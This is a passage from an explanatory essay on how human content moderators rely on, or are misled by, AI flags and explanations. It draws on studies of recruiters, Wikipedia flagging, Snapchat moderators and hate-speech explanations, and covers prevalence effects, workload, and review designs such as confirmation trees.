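All these studies used online participants. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports an earlier experiment with 181 professional recruiters. He paid them their usual rates to screen 44 applications each for a software job and told them to consider only mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's maths skills, so he knew which candidates were good enough.

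He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and practised with it on eight applications, getting feedback after each. All the recruiters had to click on a section of a CV to read it, so the software could record how much of each application they had looked at.

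Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI judged candidates less accurately than those with the 75% accurate AI. On average, those with the weaker AI put in more effort, spent more time on the applications and were less likely to automatically choose the candidate it recommended. They also got better at working with it. This study comes closest to the attention test in the table above, because it used clicks to measure how much the recruiters looked at.

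Dell'Acqua explains the result with a small model in which a person can either follow the AI or put effort into checking the case. In a simple version for moderation, suppose that checking a post always reveals the right answer, but a moderator finds it worth the effort only if the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI is wrong about 15% of posts of every kind, the moderator checks everything and the team makes no mistakes. If an upgrade then cuts the AI's error rate to 8%, the moderator stops checking, and the team is wrong about 8% of posts.

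In this example, deference is reasonable and also saves effort, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Not checking benefits the moderator, but the platform loses accuracy and gains nothing from the saved effort. In the same model, a moderator who underrates the AI checks more often and makes fewer mistakes, which fits the sceptics' higher accuracy in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that checking works. A moderator who misjudges 20% of posts even after studying them would make more mistakes by checking an AI that misjudges 8% than by following it, unless they could tell which of its outputs to doubt.

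### Whether trained moderators would do the same

Experienced professionals can have this problem too. The effects in Dell'Acqua's experiment came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, who were better at improving on the weak AI's advice. But they did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was high-quality, and thinking for themselves made them less accurate when it was always right. This suggests that experts can overrule a very good AI as well as defer to it too much. The same moderators might therefore miss violations in both ways, depending on the AI.

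Trained moderators also know the rules, and people without that knowledge missed most of the rule-based errors in the emissions task. A moderator who could spot such errors alone would make more corrections unaided, and so might stop making more of them after seeing the AI's output. Something like this may have happened in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, where seeing all of the AI's output made experienced raters less accurate on the uncertain sentences.

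Moderators who work with one AI for a long time might learn when to trust it, since they could notice that it misreads a certain dialect or can't recognise satire. But they can only learn this if they find out when it was wrong. A user whose harmless post is removed can appeal, and the moderator may hear about it. When the AI misses a violation and the moderator lets it pass, often nobody complains. Moderators could therefore learn to distrust the AI's flags but still trust it when it doesn't flag a post.

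In the Google pilot described earlier, working raters' recall rose when a language model highlighted the important passages, which is reason for some optimism. But the published results don't separate the content the model judged correctly from the content it got wrong, so raters may have corrected fewer of the model's mistakes even though their overall recall rose.

A direct test would randomly assign working moderators to review the same posts with or without the AI's output. It would score the posts the AI got right separately from those it got wrong. To explain any drop in accuracy, the researchers would also need to record how much of each post the moderators opened and vary how much work it took to disagree with the AI.

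Such a test would have to be large. Suppose moderators alone catch 37% of the violations the AI misses and assisted moderators catch 21%, roughly the difference that Shi and colleagues found. By a standard calculation, an experiment would need about 120 judgements of missed violations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the AI misses one violation in ten, finding 120 missed ones takes about 1,200 violations. The experiment would need more judgements if each moderator made many of them, because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

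## Explanations that persuade when the AI is wrong

A moderator who sees only the label "hate speech" has little information for deciding whether the AI is right. Designers often add a reason for the label, hoping that a bad reason will reveal a mistaken label. This works only if moderators find the reasons for wrong labels less convincing than the reasons for correct ones, and in several experiments they often didn't.

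Much depends on what kind of reason they see. Suppose a user writes, "A man on the bus told my mother that immigrants are parasites", and an AI wrongly labels the post hate speech. The screen could explain the label in four ways:

| Kind of explanation | What the moderator sees |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words | The post, with "immigrants are parasites" in colour |
| Rationale for one verdict | "This post is hate speech because it compares immigrants to parasites." |
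| Structured explanation | "Immigrants" tagged as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison, two elements of the platform's rule |
| Arguments for and against | For hate speech: the post contains a dehumanising comparison. Against: the author is reporting a stranger's insult. |

Only the argument against mentions that the author is quoting somebody. With the other three kinds, the moderator has to notice this without help.

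### One suggestion or several arguments

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, compared a rationale for one verdict with arguments for and against several possible verdicts. The participants were members of the public filing reports, not moderators. Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content, and a report must explain why the content is illegal. On Facebook's form for Germany, users pick from more than 20 legal provisions.

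The researchers built a similar form, recruited 489 people in Germany through Prolific, and analyzed data from 450 of them. Each participant read 12 posts, 2 of them illegal. One of the illegal posts called foreigners parasites and said they should be driven out. For each illegal post, participants chose the provision it broke and wrote their reasons. A third worked without AI. Another third saw one suggested provision, already highlighted, with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected.

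For everyone with AI help, the AI was right about one of the two illegal posts and wrong about the other. The researchers planted three kinds of mistake. A near miss was a closely related provision, such as public incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. An overbroad suggestion was a related provision that was too general, such as insult. An irrelevant suggestion had nothing to do with the post, such as forgery of data. The researchers also gave the wrong provision stronger arguments than its rivals, which often had only a token argument.

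| | No AI | One provision with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | Not compared | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Chose the right provision when the AI was right | Not compared | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | Not compared | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Quality of written reasons on 5-point scales, relative to the rationale group | 0.05 to 0.15 lower | – | From 0.01 lower to 0.07 higher |

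When the AI was wrong, participants shown the arguments did far better than those shown the rationale. When the AI was right, they were 4.7 points less accurate, which could be chance, and took about half a minute longer. The quality of participants' written reasons did not differ statistically significantly between groups. Sekwenz and colleagues warn in their abstract that a single rationale can make people's own reasons worse than unaided ones, but the ratings don't support this, since the unaided group scored slightly lower than the rationale group.

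The kind of mistake mattered a great deal. Sekwenz and colleagues report its effect as odds ratios, which convert to roughly these percentages:

| AI's mistake | Right provision chosen, with a rationale | Right provision chosen, with arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 23% | 76% |
| Overbroad | 45% | 78% |
| Irrelevant | 75% | 70% |

These are estimates, so a difference of a few points means little. When the AI gave a rationale, most people could reject its accusation of forgery against a post about foreigners, but more than three in four made a mistake when the AI's answer was wrong but close to correct. That is worrying because a capable AI probably makes more of these near misses than absurd mistakes.

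The experiment can't show whether either kind of help was better than none, because the researchers compared the unaided group with the others only on the reasons people wrote. Both groups that had help easily beat the AI, because it was designed to be wrong about half the illegal posts. People shown the rationale were right about 66% of the time, and those shown the arguments about 78%.

A real system would be right more often. If people responded the same way to an AI that was wrong on only 10% of posts, they would choose correctly about 83% of the time with the rationale and 81% with the arguments, while the AI alone would be right 90% of the time. By the same calculation, people would do better with the arguments than with the rationale once the AI was wrong more than about 14% of the time, but neither group would do better than the AI alone unless it was wrong about a fifth of the time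 or more. People might also trust a better AI more, which would make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

The task also differs from a moderator's job. Participants chose which law an illegal post broke, and the researchers left out people who had reported harmless posts, so the results provide little evidence about wrongful removals.

### Reasons for either verdict

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) asked participants to predict whether most readers would consider a post toxic. They gave participants an unreliable model's predictions and tested the effect of highlights based on the features that drove them. The highlights had no significant effect on participants' accuracy or on how often they agreed with the model, but they made the task less mentally taxing and somewhat changed the mix of mistakes.

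One likely reason is that a highlight shows which words affected the model's score, but not whether the score is right. If the model highlights a slur, the moderator learns that the slur raised the score. They would probably have seen the slur anyway, and they still have to work out whether the post's author was using it as an insult, quoting it or reclaiming it.

Language models made it possible to add reasons in full sentences. For *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), Wang, Hee and colleagues had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful and, separately, why it was not. They recruited 2,400 crowdworkers in the United States to rate the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), and showed different people different explanations.

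| Explanation shown | Average rating of non-hateful tweets | Average rating of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why the tweet is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both, side by side | 3.14 | 3.97 |

A one-sided explanation could move ratings in the wrong direction. Explanations of why a tweet was hateful raised the ratings of non-hateful tweets by about half a point, and explanations of why a tweet was harmless lowered the ratings of hateful ones by almost as much. When people saw both explanations, the average ratings barely changed.

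People weren't good at recognising the false explanations either. They found the correct explanation much more persuasive for hateful tweets (3.60 to 2.33 on a five-point scale), but for non-hateful tweets they found the false one slightly more persuasive (3.37 to 3.03). Wang and colleagues point out that some of the non-hateful tweets contained slurs or swearing, which made it harder for GPT-3 to argue convincingly that they were harmless.

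The shifts in average ratings are stronger evidence than the study's best-known figure that the explanations changed people's judgement. Wang and colleagues report that the explanations could cause people to misclassify about 20% of tweets, but they counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority of three raters who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of three others who had not. Two groups of three would have disagreed on some tweets even without explanations, especially since the researchers chose half of the tweets from those that had divided earlier annotators.

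The majority verdict still changed on a significant number of tweets when people saw two short explanations, one arguing that the tweet was hateful and one arguing that it wasn't. It changed less often with step-by-step versions, but these averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them didn't scroll to the end. The argument that the tweet was hateful came first, so those people may have read only that side.

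### Explanations from experts and from a model

*BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested whether false reasons are a problem only because models write them badly. It compared explanations by GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, with explanations the researchers wrote themselves. In the study, 454 crowdworkers acted as moderators and judged 30 posts, of which ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic and ten looked toxic but weren't. Each explanation either named the group a post targeted and the stereotype behind it, or described why a crude post was harmless.

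On the subtly toxic posts, the expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and the model's explanations raised it by 2.4. On the harmless posts that looked toxic, the expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.7 points. Both kinds added four to five seconds to a median of about 11 seconds per post. Other participants saw only the name of the targeted group and took about as long as those who read explanations, so the delay wasn't just reading time.

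Only about 40% of unaided participants flagged a post with a stereotype about transgender people, but about 60% did so after reading GPT-3.5's explanation of the stereotype. When GPT-3.5 wrongly explained that another subtly toxic post was harmless, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 39.8%. Zhang and colleagues picked these two posts as illustrations, so the effects are probably larger than usual.

Zhang and colleagues also scored each explanation as right or wrong about whether the post was toxic. Those scores give the model's own accuracy, which allows a comparison the researchers didn't set out to make. These accuracy figures use simpler yes-or-no scoring than the gains above, so the two sets can't be combined.

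| Posts | GPT-3.5's explanations | People who read them | People who read expert explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 60.0% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Harmless but toxic-looking | 90.0% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| All | 83.3% | 77.4% | 80.4% |

People who read the model's explanations were less accurate than the explanations on every kind of post. This is another case of a team doing worse than its AI, though the comparison is rough because it covers only 30 posts. The expert explanations were always right, but people who read them still misjudged more than a third of the subtly toxic posts. Better explanations would therefore mislead people less often, but people would still reject some true ones.

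### Faster decisions at Snapchat

Crowdworkers have to learn a platform's rules, but working moderators may already know them by heart, so Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) studied 25 experienced Snapchat moderators in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts: 800 without an explanation, 800 with a general paragraph from the policy, and 800 with a structured explanation. For the structured explanations, the researchers tagged the parts of the post that mattered, such as the target and the dehumanising comparison.

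The general policy text saved no time. The structured tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, which is about 22 minutes over 1,000 posts. Nine moderators became significantly faster with the tags and three became slower. All three had started with the tagged posts and may just have needed time to adjust, since about half the moderators said the posts were unlike those they usually review.

Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly. Without explanations, individual moderators' accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%, measured against the labels in an existing hate-speech dataset. Some of their apparent mistakes may be errors in those labels, or cases where Snapchat's moderators interpreted a rule differently.

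The researchers also checked whether wrong explanations misled the moderators. The best published model for producing such tags was too unreliable, so they used annotators' tags and deliberately mistagged a fifth of the posts. Half of these posts were harmless but had tags that made them look like violations. The other half were real violations tagged with a wrong reason, such as the wrong target. Moderators were about as accurate on both kinds of post as they were without explanations.

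That is reassuring about the harmless posts, on which the 25 moderators made about 2,000 judgements in each setting. It is less reassuring about the real violations, because a moderator who believed the wrong reason would still have reached the right verdict. The study also had no posts that the AI had wrongly cleared, so it can't show whether a false reason for leaving a post up would have made these moderators miss a violation.

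### Checking a reason against the post

Moderators could compare the Snapchat tags with the post, an advantage over many written rationales. One planted error was in the explanation of a post whose writer wanted to see the world with a trans boyfriend but avoid Muslim countries, which the post called "full of terrorists". The false explanation tagged the boyfriend as the target, though anyone who reads the sentence can see that the insult was aimed at the countries.

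A written rationale can hide the same kind of mistake. One tweet in Wang and colleagues' study told people to ban the Nazis before worrying about what its author was tweeting. When the researchers asked GPT-3 to explain why this was hateful, it produced three claims:

| GPT-3's claim | Check against the tweet |
|---|---|
| The tweet plays down the severity of Nazi ideology | False, because the author wants Nazis banned |
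| It suggests that people who worry about Nazi ideology are overreacting | False, because the author is complaining about people who worry about the tweets |
| Nazi ideology caused millions of deaths | True, but it has no bearing on whether the tweet is hateful |

A moderator could reject this rationale in a few seconds by rereading the tweet and checking who was worried about what. A hurried moderator might notice the serious subject and the true statement about Nazi crimes, and not reread the tweet. Three raters who saw no explanation gave the tweet 2, 2 and 4 for hatefulness. Three others who read the rationale gave it 4, 1 and 4, so the majority verdict changed from not hateful to hateful. However, six raters are too few to prove much, and those who read the rationale rated it only 2 out of 5 for persuasiveness.

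Some explanations mislead by omission, without stating anything false. Calabrese and colleagues include the post "Women like me are scum? Shut up". The correct explanation tags "Shut up" as the author's rejection of the insult, and the researchers created the false version by removing only that tag. A moderator who checks the remaining tags will find that "women" is correctly tagged as a protected group and "are scum" as dehumanising, and may remove a post that defends women. To catch the error, they have to read the untagged words too.

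Other reasons depend on facts outside the post. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the context of the tweet about Nazis, it wrote that the author was referring to a recent controversy over Twitter's bans. A moderator can't check that by rereading the tweet, and the same is true of the meaning of an unfamiliar emoji or a claim that two users are friends. To check these, the moderator needs a source they can open, such as an earlier exchange between the users.

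The Snapchat moderators said that in their regular work they most often felt unsure because of slang, unknown words and symbols, and missing cultural context. They most need an explanation in these cases, but are also least able to check it from the post alone.

### The case for and against giving reasons

A reason can supply knowledge that the moderator lacks, as GPT-3.5's explanation did with the stereotype about transgender people. It can also point them to the relevant passage. Moderators seem to want this, since 84% at Snapchat preferred the structured tags to general policy text or no explanation. Hiding the reasons wouldn't protect anyone from a wrong label, because the label alone can sway them. In the earlier experiment on toxic chatbot conversations, showing people signs of toxicity with an excerpt from the conversation measurably helped them, but showing only a verdict did not.

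The argument against showing moderators explanations is that a language model can easily write one for either verdict. GPT-3 did this for the same tweets, so a fluent explanation was hardly evidence that the verdict was right. A moderator who treats it as evidence becomes more confident without learning anything about the post. Adding an explanation to every label could therefore increase overreliance, even if moderators find the tool more helpful and decide faster.

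Showing moderators arguments for both sides may be better than giving them a rationale for a single verdict, but studies suggest that it does little for people who would otherwise have had no help. Supporters of explanations could cite Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment, where people who saw both sides had a 28-point lead over people who had read a persuasive rationale for the wrong answer. But in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, people who saw an AI-written debate did no better than the unaided group. Wang and colleagues' side-by-side explanations barely changed average ratings compared with no explanations.

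Opposing arguments may partly cancel out and leave people close to their original judgement. That would protect a skilled moderator from a bad suggestion. But a moderator less accurate than the AI would gain little, and might lose the benefit of its correct answers while spending more time on each post.

Sekwenz and colleagues suggest showing the arguments mainly on difficult or risky posts, for instance when the AI's confidence is low or the user disagrees with its suggestion, which would save time on the easy ones. But low confidence won't identify every near miss, because an AI that has learned to confuse two similar rules may do so confidently. On those posts, the moderator would see no opposing argument unless they already doubted the AI.

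## Rare violations, flagged queues and time pressure

A moderator's judgement of a post also depends on the other posts in the queue. After clearing 300 harmless comments in a row, most people expect the next one to be harmless too. An AI that sorts the posts changes this expectation, whatever label or explanation appears beside each one.

### Missing what is rare

Psychologists have found that people doing a visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe say this low-prevalence effect occurs because people stop looking sooner and demand more evidence before they report a target.

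Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed 16 licensed drivers dashboard-camera clips and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. Each clip lasted a third of a second, so the drivers could not stop looking early. Hazards appeared in 220 of 440 clips (50%) in one session and in 20 of 500 (4%) in another. The drivers missed hazards more than twice as often when hazards were rare.

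The study did not test moderators, who usually have longer than a third of a second. But the effect remained when drivers could correct accidental responses, grew when only 1% of clips contained a hazard, and persisted when the researchers warned people about it. Simply telling moderators to watch for rare violations may therefore achieve little.

The effect depended on feedback. The drivers learned after every clip whether they had been right, which taught them how rare hazards were. In earlier experiments that Kosovicheva and colleagues cite, people without feedback did the opposite and started calling purplish patches blue as blue ones became rare. Moderators seldom find out promptly whether each decision was right, so when violations are rare they might miss more of them or start treating milder posts as violations.

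Demanding more evidence for a rare target isn't always a mistake, either. In signal detection theory, the criterion that minimises the expected harm from errors is

best criterion = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (harm of a wrongful removal / harm of a missed violation)] / d′

where p is the prevalence and ln is the natural logarithm. For a moderator with a d′ of 2, the best criterion gives these recall figures:

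| Prevalence | Recall if both errors are equally bad | Recall if a miss is 24 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 99% |
| 10% | 46% | 93% |
| 4% | 28% | 84% |
| 1% | 10% | 61% |

A platform that scores moderators on overall accuracy treats missing a violation and flagging an acceptable post as equally bad. When violations are rare, this scoring rewards moderators for missing most of them.

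### Both sides of a filter

An AI filter makes violations more common in the flagged queue and rarer among the remaining posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* gives figures from which to estimate both changes. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2% of the AI's scores. For 100,000 tweets, that works out roughly as follows:

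| | Tweets | Hateful tweets | Prevalence | One hateful tweet in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 100,000 | 290 | 0.29% | 345 |
| Top 3.2% of scores | 3,200 | 145 | 4.5% | 22 |
| The rest | 96,800 | 145 | 0.15% | 668 |

Hateful tweets are about 16 times as common in the flagged queue as in the whole stream, but they still make up only 4.5% of the queue. Hazards were about that rare when the drivers missed so many of them. When the filter is weak, moderators may therefore face a low-prevalence search even in the flagged queue.

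Hateful tweets are far harder to find among the tweets the AI didn't flag. Someone reading 100 of these an hour would come across a hateful one about every seven hours, or roughly once per shift. Moderators have to check these tweets to raise recall above the AI's, but they may well stop expecting to find anything.

As the AI improves, its flags become easier to check but its misses become harder to find. In the earlier example of an AI with 90% recall and 31% precision, only one in 971 unflagged posts was a violation.

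Many moderation experiments resemble flagged queues in that violations are common. More than half of the comments in the LLM-C3MOD test were offensive, and more than half of Zefr's videos were unsuitable. If the low-prevalence effect carries over to moderation, people in these tests probably catch a larger share of violations than they would among posts the AI hadn't flagged.

### An AI trained on the wrong mix

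People can also make mistakes by paying too little attention to how common something is, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* gives the example of a breast cancer test that detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive result have it, far fewer than most people guess. A moderator who treats each flag as near proof of a violation makes the same mistake.

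The experiment in that paper tested how this tendency combines with class imbalance, a fault that arises when an AI's training data contain far more examples of one category than of others. The AI then favours the common category. A model trained mostly on hate speech might wrongly flag many harmless posts, while one trained almost entirely on harmless posts might rarely flag anything.

The 46 participants, members of the public in the UK, used lists of symptoms to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, flu or dengue fever. The instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. They judged 60 cases with a model trained on equal numbers of the three diseases and 60 with a model trained mostly on dengue. The researchers picked the cases so that each model was right about exactly half of them.

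| | Balanced model | Model trained mostly on dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Participants switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one | 55% | 12% |
| Participants kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | 58% | 75% |

The two models were equally accurate on these cases, so accuracy can't explain the difference. Participants seem to have noticed that one model predicted dengue too often, and then ignored it even when it was right. Its advice still raised the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold by more than half, while the balanced model's advice lowered those odds by about a fifth. As they worked with the dengue-heavy model, they also chose dengue more often before seeing its advice.

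The researchers conclude that the AI's bias and base-rate neglect reinforced each other. But the cases shown with the dengue-heavy model included a disproportionate number of dengue patients, which contradicted the instructions. Participants who rejected a dengue diagnosis may sometimes have been sensibly using the base rate they had been given.

Moderators with a flagged queue could face the same conflict. Violations may be much more common in the queue than on the platform as a whole. If so, a moderator who assumes they are rare will reject too many correct flags. Telling moderators how often flags in their queue are correct would give them a better initial estimate. The experiment didn't test this, and it varied the AI's training data rather than the prevalence of violations in a queue.

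### Just above and just below the cut-off

Flagged posts are usually worse than unflagged ones, so it is hard to measure how much the flag itself changes people's decisions. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, dealt with this by studying Wikipedia edits whose AI scores fell very close to a cut-off. Wikipedia's AI estimates how likely an edit is to damage an article, and a tool called RCFilters flags edits that score above set cut-offs. Edits just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, so a sudden jump at the cut-off in how often people undo them is probably due to the flag.

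The study covered 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. The people who undo edits there are mostly ordinary volunteers. The ranges below are the researchers' estimates, with 95% credible intervals, for the English edition:

| Flag | Undone within 48 hours, just below the cut-off | Undone within 48 hours, just above it |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | 5.5% to 5.8% | 16.8% to 17.7% |
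| "Likely damaging" | 24.3% to 25.8% | 46.1% to 48.7% |
| "Very likely damaging" | 72.1% to 73.5% | 79.5% to 81.0% |

The weakest flag roughly tripled the chance that somebody would undo an edit. It may have led volunteers to open edits they would otherwise have skipped, or made them more willing to undo edits they would have opened anyway. The data can't separate these explanations. The figures for the strongest flag are less reliable, because bots on some editions automatically undo edits flagged at that level.

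The jumps don't show how much damage Wikipedia caught overall. Volunteers have limited time, so flags may have drawn them away from unflagged edits. That would make the jumps larger, because volunteers would undo fewer of the edits just below the cut-off. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare Wikipedia before and after it introduced the AI, but the rate at which people undid edits varied too much over time.

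The researchers looked for signs that flags led volunteers to undo harmless edits. They counted an undo as controversial if a third person restored the edit. Among undone edits by people without accounts, the controversial share fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" cut-off. This is mildly reassuring, but a third person has to notice the mistake, and the flag could sway that person too.

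Flags also changed whom the volunteers suspected. Just below the "likely damaging" cut-off, volunteers undid 33.5% of edits by people without accounts and 15.5% of edits by people with them. Just above it, they undid 50.2% and 44.5%. Without a flag, volunteers apparently trusted account holders more, and the flag removed most of this advantage. The flag did not narrow every gap, since at the "maybe damaging" cut-off it had a larger effect on account holders without a profile page, a common sign of a newcomer, than on those with one.

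### Hints in long videos

A similar division can arise within a single video when an AI marks some minutes as suspicious and leaves the rest unmarked. In *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested such hints with Google's reviewers, who have limited time per video and hundreds of detailed rules to apply. The first version showed a line graph of the AI's scores for seven rules along the video's timeline. The second covered 18 rules and added marked segments that reviewers could accept or reject.

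Two ordinary reviewers and one expert judged each video separately. The experts had no productivity targets and could take longer, so their decisions served as the reference labels. The researchers report only relative changes, so a 14% rise in recall could mean an increase from 50% to 57%.

| Change | Videos | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph added | Live traffic | +9.8% | +1.4% |
| Segments added to the graph | Live traffic | +10.0% | +5.6% |
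| Graph added | Only videos with hints | +4.2% | +3.6% |
| Segments added to the graph | Only videos with hints | +7.0% | +14.3% |

Violations outside the marked segments counted toward recall, at least in part. The experts looked beyond those segments, so if a video's only violation was in an unmarked part, an ordinary reviewer who cleared the video lost recall. When ordinary reviewers had the marked segments, 56% of the violations they submitted didn't overlap with any marked segment.

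Deodhar and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers weren't relying too heavily on the AI. It shows that reviewers kept looking, but not that they looked as hard as they would have without hints. Testing that would have required comparing how many violations reviewers found in the unmarked parts with and without hints. The recall figures also score whole videos, so a reviewer who accepted a hint about nudity and missed an unmarked threat later could still get full credit. Li and colleagues describe a well-known tendency to miss a second target after finding a first, which makes such a mistake plausible.

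With the line graph, reviewers spent 14% less time on violating videos longer than ten minutes and 20% less on those longer than half an hour. They may have found the violations faster or skipped more of the unmarked footage.

### How much people can review

Moderators at large platforms handle 600 to 800 items a day, according to a 2020 report cited in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. Over an eight-hour shift, that leaves 36 to 48 seconds for each item. A moderator working at that speed has a strong incentive to look only at what the AI flags.

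The hate-speech study simulated what Twitter's moderators could achieve if an AI ranked tweets for them by likely hatefulness and early engagement, meaning likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. In the simulation,

tweets reviewed per day = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day / reviewers per tweet

If each tweet needs three reviewers, a moderator who checks 100 tweets an hour for eight hours adds about 267 reviewed tweets a day. The researchers used staffing figures the company reported in 2023 and assumed that 31% of moderators worked on hate speech. That workforce would prevent an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. About 1,000 moderators were enough for good results in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many for a similar result. Preventing 80% of the engagement in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's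 annual revenue, so the researchers blame persistent hate speech on staffing rather than technical limits.

This result assumes that reviewers correctly handle every hateful tweet they see, before anyone else engages with it. The researchers call their assumptions conservative because platforms probably spend less effort on each tweet than the study assumes. That makes the effort estimate cautious, but the assumption about accuracy is optimistic, especially since the study's own trained annotators agreed only moderately on what was hateful. The measure of success also leaves out harmless tweets that reviewers wrongly remove.

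If each reviewer caught only 70% of the hateful tweets they saw, the effect would depend on whether reviewers missed the same ones. With unrelated misses, a majority of three would catch 78%, and the engagement prevented would fall from 24.5% to about 19%. If all three always missed the same tweets, it would fall to about 17%. (Both figures assume that reviewers are equally likely to miss popular and obscure tweets.)

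Li and colleagues studied a simple version of this problem by showing people the same displays twice and asking them to find a T among Ls. When the letters were clear, missing a T once didn't predict missing it again, but when the letters were faint and the background was noisy, people missed some of the same Ts both times. By analogy, a second review should help most with obvious violations that somebody overlooked by chance, and less with obscure ones.

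The simulation also assumes that reviewers make no more mistakes when they hurry. Suppose moderators review the top 3.2% of tweets, which include half of the hateful ones. If they catch 90% of the hateful tweets they see, they catch 45% of all hateful tweets. If working twice as fast let them reach 60% of the hateful tweets but cut their catch rate to 75%, they would still catch only 45%. Hateful tweets become rarer further down the ranking, so each increase in speed reaches fewer new ones, while hurrying makes mistakes more likely throughout the queue.

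### A flag that arrived in time

A moderator can agree with a correct AI flag and still fail to stop people from seeing the post. In August 2026, a US blogger harmed himself during a TikTok livestream. According to LBC's *TikTok whistleblower warns AI moderation risks a 'generation’s mental health'*, the stream stayed online for about 15 minutes while viewers reported it thousands of times. TikTok told Vanity Fair that its AI had flagged the stream within minutes and sent it to a human moderator, who got an "error" message when trying to take it down.

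If that account is right, the AI flagged a real violation, the moderator agreed, and the process failed afterwards, so neither complacency nor underreliance caused the delay. If recall is measured only from final decisions, the livestream counts as caught, even though many people had already seen it.

A platform could distinguish such delays from poor judgement by recording when the AI flagged a post, when the moderator opened it, when they decided, and when the post went offline. A long wait before the moderator opened it would suggest too few staff or a badly ordered queue, while a long wait after the decision would suggest faulty software. A complacent moderator might instead open an unflagged post and quickly decide to leave it up.

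TikTok doesn't give these times in the accounts LBC reports, and "within minutes" could cover much of the quarter of an hour. Martha Dark, co-founder of the campaign group Foxglove, complained that the company credits AI with its successes but blamed an individual moderator for this failure. An error message, however, would suggest a fault in TikTok's own tools.

Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator who is taking legal action against the company, told LBC that she reported a copy of the video on 19 August. An hour later, TikTok replied that it had reviewed the clip and found "no violations". That looks like a mistake in judging the video rather than a delay in removing it, but the reported reply doesn't show whether a person, an AI or both made the decision.

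## Ways of dividing the work that avoid the loss

Moderators given better information, such as arguments for both verdicts, must still work out when the AI is wrong. A platform can rely less on that skill by changing how it divides posts between moderators and the AI. It can also check moderators' decisions against known answers, which gives them a chance to learn the AI's weaknesses.

| Arrangement | How it works | What people review | What gets through | Tested on moderation? |
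|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judgement | A person and the AI decide separately, and a second person settles disagreements | Every post once, disputed posts twice | Mistakes that the AI and a person share | No, but on fake reviews, deepfakes and headlines |
| Escalation | The AI decides unless software predicts that it will be wrong | Posts with a high predicted risk of error | Mistakes the software doesn't predict | Yes, mostly without live reviewers |
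| Conditional delegation | The AI acts only on posts covered by rules that people wrote | Sample posts beforehand, and possibly posts outside the rules | Violations outside the rules | Yes, with crowdworkers |
| Feedback | Moderators decide with the AI's help, then learn the right answer | The same posts as before | Mistakes nobody ever discovers | No |
| Hidden test posts and random audits | The platform measures what moderators and the AI miss | Test posts and a sample of unflagged posts | Rare violations unlike the test posts | Not in any experiment described earlier |

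### Two people and an AI

To keep the AI from swaying the moderator, a platform can have the moderator judge the post without seeing the AI's verdict. If the two agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a second moderator, also working without help, decides. Overruling the AI therefore requires two people to disagree with it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call this a hybrid confirmation tree.

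Let h be a moderator's accuracy and a the AI's. If their mistakes are unrelated, then

accuracy of the tree = ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

Suppose moderators are right about 80% of posts and the AI about 85%, and a second moderator judges only the posts on which the first moderator and the AI disagree. Out of 100 posts, the first moderator and the AI are both right about 68. The first moderator is right and the AI wrong on another 12, and the second moderator sides with the first on 9.6 of them. The AI is right and the first moderator wrong on 17, and the second moderator sides with the AI on 13.6, which brings accuracy to 91.2%. The second moderator judges 29 posts, so each post takes an average of 1.29 human decisions. Three moderators without an AI, with the third judging only when the first two disagree, would reach 89.6% accuracy and make 2.32 decisions per post.

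The tree doesn't always beat the AI. It gains when both people correct an AI mistake and loses when both wrongly reject a correct verdict, so it does better than the AI only if
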